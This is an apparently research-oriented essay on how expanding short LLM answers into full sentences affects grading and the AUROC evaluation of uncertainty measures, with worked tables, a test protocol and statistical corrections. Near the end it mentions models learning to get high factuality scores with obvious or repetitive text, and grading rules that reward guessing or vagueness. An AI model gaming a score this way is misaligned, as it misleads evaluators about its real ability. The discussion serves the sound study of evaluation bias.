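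Counting tokens scores 0.10 higher than semantic entropy with ROUGE-L labels and about 0.10 lower with judge labels. ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of these answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct. In another experiment in the paper, repeating an answer's sentences four more times raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information. Expansion also adds words, so a test with this kind of grader could show a gain that doesn't come from better comparisons.

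Dividing by length does not fully solve the problem. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that measures which average over tokens often give longer outputs lower uncertainty scores. They fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length and subtract the prediction from each score. But length can also reflect quality, as in their tests, where longer solutions to arithmetic problems were more often wrong. In such cases, they add back the part of the trend that matches the change in quality. Estimating that part also requires reliable labels.

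### When expansion makes a correct answer fail

Expansion can create false negatives if the grader uses F1 and the reference stays short. With "Three" as the reference:

| Answer | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1.00 | 1 |
| Three students became heroes | 0.40 | 1 |
| Three high school students became heroes | 0.29 | 1 |

The last answer's F1 is 2/7, which is below the common threshold of 0.5 and just below the 0.3 used in *The Illusion of Progress*. An answer of n different words that contains a one-word reference has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.5 allows at most three words and a threshold of 0.3 allows five. The extender's use of "high school" is enough to change the verdict at 0.3.

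Recall avoids this error but can give wrong answers too much credit. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model can get a high recall by listing several wrong answers along with the right one. An extender can accidentally have the same effect when the question contains the right answer. If the question is "Which is bigger, the Sun or the Moon?" and the reference is "Sun", the raw answer "Moon" has a recall of 0, but the extended answer "The Moon is bigger than the Sun" has a recall of 1 because it contains "Sun".

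Expanded answers also get longer as questions do, which can give the grader and the uncertainty measure a new shared bias. D-UE tends to give expanded answers to long questions lower uncertainty scores because of its word-overlap term. If the evaluator compares expanded answers with short references by F1, long questions also produce more false negatives. Correct answers with low uncertainty are then marked wrong, so D-UE's AUROC should come out too low. If the evaluator expands the references as well, wrong answers to long questions share most of the reference's words and may be marked correct, so the AUROC should come out too high.

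### How Da and colleagues labelled their answers

Da and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label answers instead of counting words. They gave it the question, the reference and an "actual answer", and asked it to rate their consistency from 0 to 100. Answers that scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as correct. People checked the labels and found that about 95% were accurate, but the paper doesn't report how many answers they checked or which question sets these came from.

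The paper also does not state whether GPT-3.5 graded raw or expanded answers, only that D-UE takes the expanded answers as input. The phrase "actual answer" suggests the raw version, since the paper usually calls the expanded one "augmented". If GPT-3.5 graded raw answers, D-UE and the older measures shared one set of labels, so the labels cannot explain the difference between them. If it graded expanded answers, the measures may still have shared labels, but those labels would reflect any facts the extender had added or corrected.

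The 95% figure doesn't show how accurate the labels were on each question set. If a grader is wrong about 5% of answers and its errors are independent of the uncertainty scores, the first formula above implies that no measure can have an AUROC above about 0.975. Yet one of the older measures reached 0.997 on NLQuAD. Either the labels were more accurate there, or the labeling errors tended to match that measure's scores.

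The CoQA test where GPT-3.5 both wrote and graded the answers carries another risk. If a model repeats a mistake in every sample, the uncertainty score is low, and the same model may be more likely to accept that mistake when grading. Santilli and colleagues similarly warn about using one model both as the judge and within the uncertainty measure. The reference answer in the prompt should reduce this risk, but a different judge would be safer.

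### Recent advice on labels

Most researchers don't check their automatic labels against human ones. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published from 2020 to 2026. Of the 61 that used automatic labels, only 14 compared them with human labels.

Ilia and Aziz then collected human labels for four small models' answers to 300 questions, and ranked seven uncertainty measures by AUROC. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the measure that ranked first with human labels had an average rank of 1.5 with good graders, 6.0 with mediocre ones and 6.3 with bad ones. But for Llama-3.2-3B on another question set, the best measure stayed near the top even with bad graders. So a grader's accuracy only roughly predicts whether it will rank measures correctly. Ilia and Aziz recommend validating a grader by comparing the AUROCs and rankings it produces with those from human labels.

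Small checks that measure only the judge's accuracy are more common. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a judge scores only the first answer that each model generates, and people disagreed with it on fewer than 6% of 100 samples. A check of 100 outputs in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) found a single mistake by the judge, on a longer, paraphrased answer. These low error rates are reassuring, but 100 samples contain too few errors to show whether the judge's mistakes depend on the uncertainty score.

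Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend keeping the uncertainty scores fixed, computing a separate AUROC from the labels given by each of several judges and prompts, and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. They also show how much a researcher could improve a measure's ranking by choosing a favourable grader. Perplexity was among the three best measures in 12.5% of cases with the averaged judges, but in 44.4% when they picked the grader that suited it best. Where possible, they prefer tasks that need no judge, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

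Even with perfect labels, AUROC would not detect that expansion had made every score far too low. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that also penalize inaccurate estimates of the probability of an error, and tests them on TriviaQA answers with manually checked labels. Such metrics are useful if people will use the score itself to decide whether to trust an answer, but an evaluator would first have to convert D-UE's score to a probability.

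### Changing one thing at a time

*Why Don't You Know?* compares uncertainty measures on matched versions of the same questions and keeps the form and length of the answers similar, so that a difference can be traced to the one thing that changed. A test of expansion can follow the same principle with two separate comparisons:

| What changes | What stays fixed | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The samples: raw, raw with the question in front, or expanded | Labels of one raw answer per question | A higher AUROC |
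| The labels: from raw answers or from expanded ones | The uncertainty scores | AUROCs and rankings closer to those from human labels |

For the first comparison, people should label the raw answers. A judge that sees the question and the reference can label them instead if people check a sample. The evaluator can add a fourth version of the samples that puts each answer into a neutral sentence, such as "The answer to the question is Paris". If this works as well as expansion, the gain came from the sentence form and not from the question's words. Measures based on token probabilities should keep using the raw answers, because the extender, not the model under test, chose the added words.

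In the second comparison, a higher AUROC is not a success in itself, as the four-question example showed. Both comparisons should include answer length as a measure. If length predicts the grader's labels much better than it predicts human labels, the grader is probably biased by length.

The evaluator also needs enough human labels. With 150 correct and 150 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.026 by a common approximation. A sample of that size is enough to detect a reversal like the one on NQ-Open, but not to confirm a gain of 0.003, the average difference between D-UE and EigV. Using the same questions and labels for both versions makes the comparison more precise. The evaluator can then resample the questions many times and report how much the difference between the two AUROCs varies.

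## Testing whether expansion corrects errors or adds them

A faulty expansion can make a wrong or empty answer pass in at least five ways. The examples in this table are invented:

| What the extender does | Question | Raw answer | Expanded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the answer from its own knowledge | What is the chemical symbol for tungsten? | "A single letter" | The chemical symbol for tungsten is W |
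| Corrects a mistake | When did people first land on the Moon? | "1968" | People first landed on the Moon in 1969 |
| Asserts a false assumption in the question | When did Thomas Edison invent the telephone? | "1876" | Thomas Edison invented the telephone in 1876 |
| Drops a hedge | Which planet has the most known moons? | "Saturn, or possibly Jupiter" | Saturn has the most known moons |
| Makes a vague phrase precise | How high is Mount Kilimanjaro? | "Nearly six thousand metres" | Mount Kilimanjaro is 5,895 metres high |

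The first two expansions credit the model under test with facts it did not state. The third is false, but a grader that mainly checks the year may accept it, because Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. An extender can also overwrite an objection. If the model had replied "Bell did that, in 1876", the same expansion would replace a correct answer with a false one.

The grading standard determines whether the last two raw answers should fail. FactForm, a grader that Feng and colleagues propose, gives an answer that lists several candidates about a quarter of the credit it gives a single correct answer. Dropping "or possibly Jupiter" would therefore raise the score roughly fourfold.

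Some of these errors follow from the instructions. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) includes a prompt to replace any inaccurate or incomplete claim with a corrected, more detailed one. This can work because a later step checks the original text for errors. If the grader saw only the rewritten claims, the same prompt would remove the mistakes the grader was supposed to find. The prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) instead forbids the model to change information, even if the information is wrong, and instructs it to reuse the original wording where possible. Claimify similarly writes out abbreviations only if the full form appears in the question or context.

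### How often rewriting changes the meaning

Dropped hedges are the error that recent studies have measured most thoroughly. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences and had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. Certainty changed in 38–64% of sentences about scientific findings and in 24–38% of sentences from radiology reports. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. These rates are approximate because people who judged a sample of the pairs often disagreed with one another.

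Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty reduced the share of changed scientific paraphrases only from 51% to 40%. Making the output deterministic, a common choice in evaluations, increased the distortion. The procedure of Da and colleagues rewrites each answer twice, and repeated rewriting also increased the distortion in radiology. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences there after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

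Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found a similar pattern when three models summarized clinical notes or rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, the models turned 38–45% of the findings they kept into definite statements. Telling them to preserve uncertainty lowered this to 24–29% in summaries but only to 34–40% in patient versions. A program matched the findings, and about a third of them were plain negations, so these figures are not a clean error rate for words like "possible". When asked directly, one of the models correctly classified a phrase's certainty 78% of the time, so a separate check may catch changes that a model makes while rewriting.

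Other changes depend heavily on the model. Huang measured the share of extracted claims that followed from the source text and found 95% for Qwen3-32B, 80% for Mistral-NeMo-12B and 11% for Llama-3.2-3B. The last figure is so low that the model probably failed at the task altogether. A much smaller model trained specifically to split claims reached 99%, so size is not the only factor.

None of these studies tested an extender on short answers, which contain fewer hedges than medical or scientific prose. The greater risk with short answers may be that they contain nothing to expand. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a rule-based program extracted final answers from model responses, and people inspected 160 cases in which it had failed. Only two contained a valid answer. The other 158 offered irrelevant explanations, repeated the answer choices or gave no answer, so an extender that always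 had to return a statement would have had to invent one for each.

### A test protocol

An evaluator can measure both effects of expansion by grading the same answers twice:

1. **Choose the answers.** Include many wrong answers, refusals and evasions, because an ordinary sample from a good model contains too few. Mark any question that makes a false assumption.
2. **Label the raw answers.** Two people decide independently whether each answer is correct, without seeing its expansion or the grader's verdicts. A third settles disagreements.
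3. **Expand every answer.** The extender receives the question and the raw answer, but never the reference or an earlier verdict. It must be able to return "no answer".
4. **Check every expansion.** A person or a separate model decides whether the question and the original answer together entail it.
5. **Grade both versions.** Use the same grader, instructions and reference, and save both verdicts.
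6. **Count the changed verdicts.** Count them separately for correct and wrong answers, and in both directions.

Feng and colleagues followed a similar order, scoring all 998 answers and sealing the results before anyone labelled them. They then labelled every answer on which their grader disagreed with any of three judges, plus a random sample of the rest, and weighted the results to represent the full set. Someone evaluating expansion could likewise label only the answers whose verdicts changed and a random sample of the others, which is needed because the grader can misjudge an answer both with and without expansion.

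The third step should follow the parser in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), which must not invent content and returns "ABSTAIN" if the model declined to answer. That study's grader accepts a short answer only if it matches the reference without extra assumptions.

The entailment check in the fourth step should catch four of the five errors in the opening table. For example, "Nearly six thousand metres" does not entail 5,895 metres. The check can miss the false assumption about Edison, because the question and answer together imply that he invented the telephone. The evaluator therefore has to mark questions with false assumptions in advance.

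The checker also needs a way to report missing support. Katranidis and Barany had models decide whether deliberately incomplete answers supported 281 facts. With a plain true-or-false prompt, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with people on 44% of the facts it judged, mostly because it accepted facts that the answer did not contain. Requiring a structured reply reduced this to 8.5%, and adding the option "not clear from the given passage" reduced it to 6.7%. Asking for a supporting quotation did not always help, and on answers written without access to the source it raised Claude 3 Opus's error rate from 15% to 24%, partly because the model accepted a whole statement when the quotation supported only half of it.

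Grading the raw answers a second time shows how many verdicts change by chance. In the study by Feng and colleagues, a judge that marked answers correct or incorrect changed its verdict on about 2% of them between runs. At that rate, about four verdicts in a test of 200 answers could change without any expansion.

The evaluator can also test the extender with planted answers, which requires no new human labels. The evaluator replaces some answers with "I don't know" and others with known errors, then counts how often the extender produces a definite answer or a correction.

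Statistics that need no labels cannot replace this protocol. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated a standard reliability coefficient of 0.5223 for a judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts known to be perfect. The coefficients were almost identical even though comparison with human or other trusted labels showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the facts missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present.

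### A worked example with 200 answers

Suppose people have labelled 120 answers correct and 80 wrong. The grader gives these results before and after expansion:

| | Raw answers | Expanded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 84 of 120 | 108 of 120 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| False-negative rate | 30% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Grading accuracy | 80% | 88% |
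| Share of all answers accepted | 44% | 60% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 4.5% | 10% |

Expansion makes the grader more accurate overall, but it also triples the false-positive rate. The grader now accepts 60% of the answers, which matches the share that are actually correct, only because it still rejects 12 correct answers and accepts 12 wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy were higher or lower than 60%, the two kinds of error would not cancel out.

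The totals do not show how many verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. They could have come from these counts:

| | Rejected, then accepted | Accepted, then rejected | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 27 | 3 | +24 |
| Wrong answers | 9 | 1 | +8 |

McNemar's test, a significance test for paired verdicts, uses only the answers whose verdict changed. If expansion had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 among the wrong answers would then be 22/1,024, or about 0.02, and the chance of one at least as uneven as 27 to 3 among the correct answers would be below 0.0001. Both the improvement and the damage are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

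If 12 wrong answers had gone from rejected to accepted and 4 from accepted to rejected, the totals would be the same, with a net change of +8, but the probability would be 0.08. The evidence of harm would be weaker even though more verdicts had changed.

The test also needs enough wrong answers. If only 20 of the 200 were wrong, a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 15% would mean the grader accepted three wrong answers instead of one, which the test could not distinguish from chance. Even with 80 wrong answers, the 95% interval around the 15% rate would run from about 9% to 24%.

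McNemar's test treats the answers as independent, but answers to the same question may not be. In Zhu's test, 5 of the 130 checklist facts accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. An evaluator with several answers per question should resample whole questions to estimate the uncertainty.

### Correcting the score after expansion

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking Youden's J before correcting the share accepted with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

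**J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate**

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones has a J of 0. In the example, expansion raises J from 0.65 to 0.75. The corrected score is (0.44 − 0.05)/0.65 = 0.60 before expansion and (0.60 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.60 after it. The two scores have to agree here because the rates come from the same 200 answers.

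The higher J matters when the evaluator applies the rates to new answers. Let t and f be the true-positive and false-positive rates, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of correct and wrong answers used to measure them. For a very large new test in which a share p of the answers is correct, a formula from Lee and colleagues simplifies to

**variance of the corrected score = [p² × t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / J²**

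If 60% of the new answers are correct, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with raw answers and 6 with expanded ones. Expansion can therefore improve an estimate of a model's accuracy even though it leads the grader to accept more wrong answers.

This works only if the rates also hold for the new answers. Fiedler found that one judge had a J of 0.38 on biology answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's rates to correct another's score can make the better model look worse. Expansion could make the rates differ if one model writes fragments and the other writes full sentences, so the evaluator should measure the rates for each model separately.

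### When the cost of errors justifies expansion

In the example, expansion removes 24 false negatives and adds 8 false positives. It is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer costs less than three times as much as rejecting a correct one. More generally, if p is the share of correct answers, the highest acceptable cost ratio is

**p × fall in false-negative rate / [(1 − p) × rise in false-positive rate]**

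With the rates from the example, the limit depends strongly on how often the model is right:

| Share of answers that are correct | Expansion is worthwhile if a false positive costs less than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 false negatives |
| 60% | 3 false negatives |
| 90% | 18 false negatives |

A researcher who compares models might give both errors the same weight. Expansion would then improve the grading whenever more than a third of the answers are correct. A hospital that uses the grader to approve medical advice might count a false positive as 20 times worse than a false negative. Expansion would then not be worthwhile in any row of the table, though the hospital could still use it to select answers for a person to review.

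In the fire-safety test from *Beyond Case Law*, the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and correctly rejected another 27.1%. Expansion could fix at most the wrong rejections, but a careless extender could lead the judge to accept any of the answers it had correctly rejected.

False negatives can also be harmful, particularly if the grader's labels determine when a system answers. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose rules that adjust a model's stated confidence. They scored each rule by the mean squared difference between the confidence and the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The chosen rules scored 0.239 better than the unadjusted confidence on exact-match labels, but 0.103 worse on human labels.

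When exact matching rejected a correct answer, grading favoured whichever rule had given that answer less confidence. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules would have withheld 57 more correct answers and only 8 more wrong ones per 100 answers. On new questions, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Expansion could prevent this mistake, but if it caused wrong answers to be accepted, grading would favour overconfident rules instead.

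### Who should get credit for recovered content

Suppose someone asks how many legs a spider has, and a model replies "Two more than an ant". The reply is correct, but only a reader who knows that ants have six legs can use it. An extender that writes "A spider has eight legs" does the addition, so the reader doesn't need to know how many legs an ant has.

The case for giving the model credit is that many tests are supposed to measure what it knows, and marking it wrong for its phrasing would confuse knowledge with the ability to follow a format. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), which tests methods for improving the instructions and notes given to a model, shows how much format can affect scores. One method raised Gemma 4's score from 67.7% to 73.8%. When another model extracted the final answers from the failed responses, the score with the method rose to 92.6%, but the method's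 gain shrank from 6.1 points to 1.5. Most of the apparent improvement had come from Gemma 4 following the answer format more closely.

The argument against expanding answers before grading them is that users receive only the model's reply. If a patient asks how many tablets to take and the model answers "The usual dose", it doesn't matter to the patient whether the model could have given the number. A program that requires a number can't use that reply either. In both cases, following the format and giving a complete answer are part of the task.

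The two views agree on most simple expansions. Someone who asks for the capital of France understands "Paris" without the question's words, so adding them gives the model no undeserved credit. The views differ when the missing content comes from outside the question. A completed answer is then poor evidence of what the model under test knows, because the extender may have supplied the fact. Asking the original model to restate its answer in full would be a better test, although its second reply could also differ in meaning from its first.

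An evaluator can report more than one score. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* records whether each verdict came from a fixed rule, the usual judge or a fallback judge that reads answers the rules could not interpret, which keeps strict scores separate from those that rely on the fallback. An evaluation of expansion could likewise report how many answers pass as written, how many pass only after adding the question's words, and how many need outside knowledge. A test of usefulness to readers would count only the first two groups, and might exclude some of the second if another program has to use the raw answer.

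### Whether expansion rewards vague answers

Grading rules can affect how models answer if developers use the scores to train or select models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. Expansion could create the opposite incentive by making a vague answer safer than a precise one.

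Suppose a model is 60% sure of the year of an event and 95% sure of the decade. The table shows the model's expected score for three possible answers. In the last row, the extender adds a year to any answer that lacks one, and the added year is right 90% of the time.

| Scoring rule | Exact year | Decade | "Some time ago" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the exact year counts | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| A correct decade gets half credit | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 |
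| A correct decade gets 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0 |
| The extender fills in the year | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first rule encourages the model to guess the year. With partial credit, the model scores higher on average by naming the decade if its chance of being right about the decade, multiplied by the credit, exceeds its chance of being right about the year. FactForm's basic score for a coarser answer is 0.85 when the evidence is inconclusive. That would favour the decade here, which may be reasonable if a reliable decade is more useful than a doubtful year. The last rule can't be justified this way, because an empty answer scores as well as an informative one.

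This incentive is a prediction, since none of these studies trained a model on scores from expanded answers. The closest evidence is from Jiang and colleagues, who showed that models can learn to get high factuality scores by writing obvious or repetitive text. An evaluation that isn't used for training would not teach a model to be vague, but it could still rank a vague model too high.

Leaving unreadable answers out of the score can have a similar effect. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* excludes multiple-choice answers that neither the rules nor the fallback judge can interpret. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 20 of its 30 wrong answers become unreadable, its score rises from 70% to 87.5% (70 of 80). An evaluator can prevent this increase by counting empty and unreadable answers as failures and putting honest refusals in a separate category.
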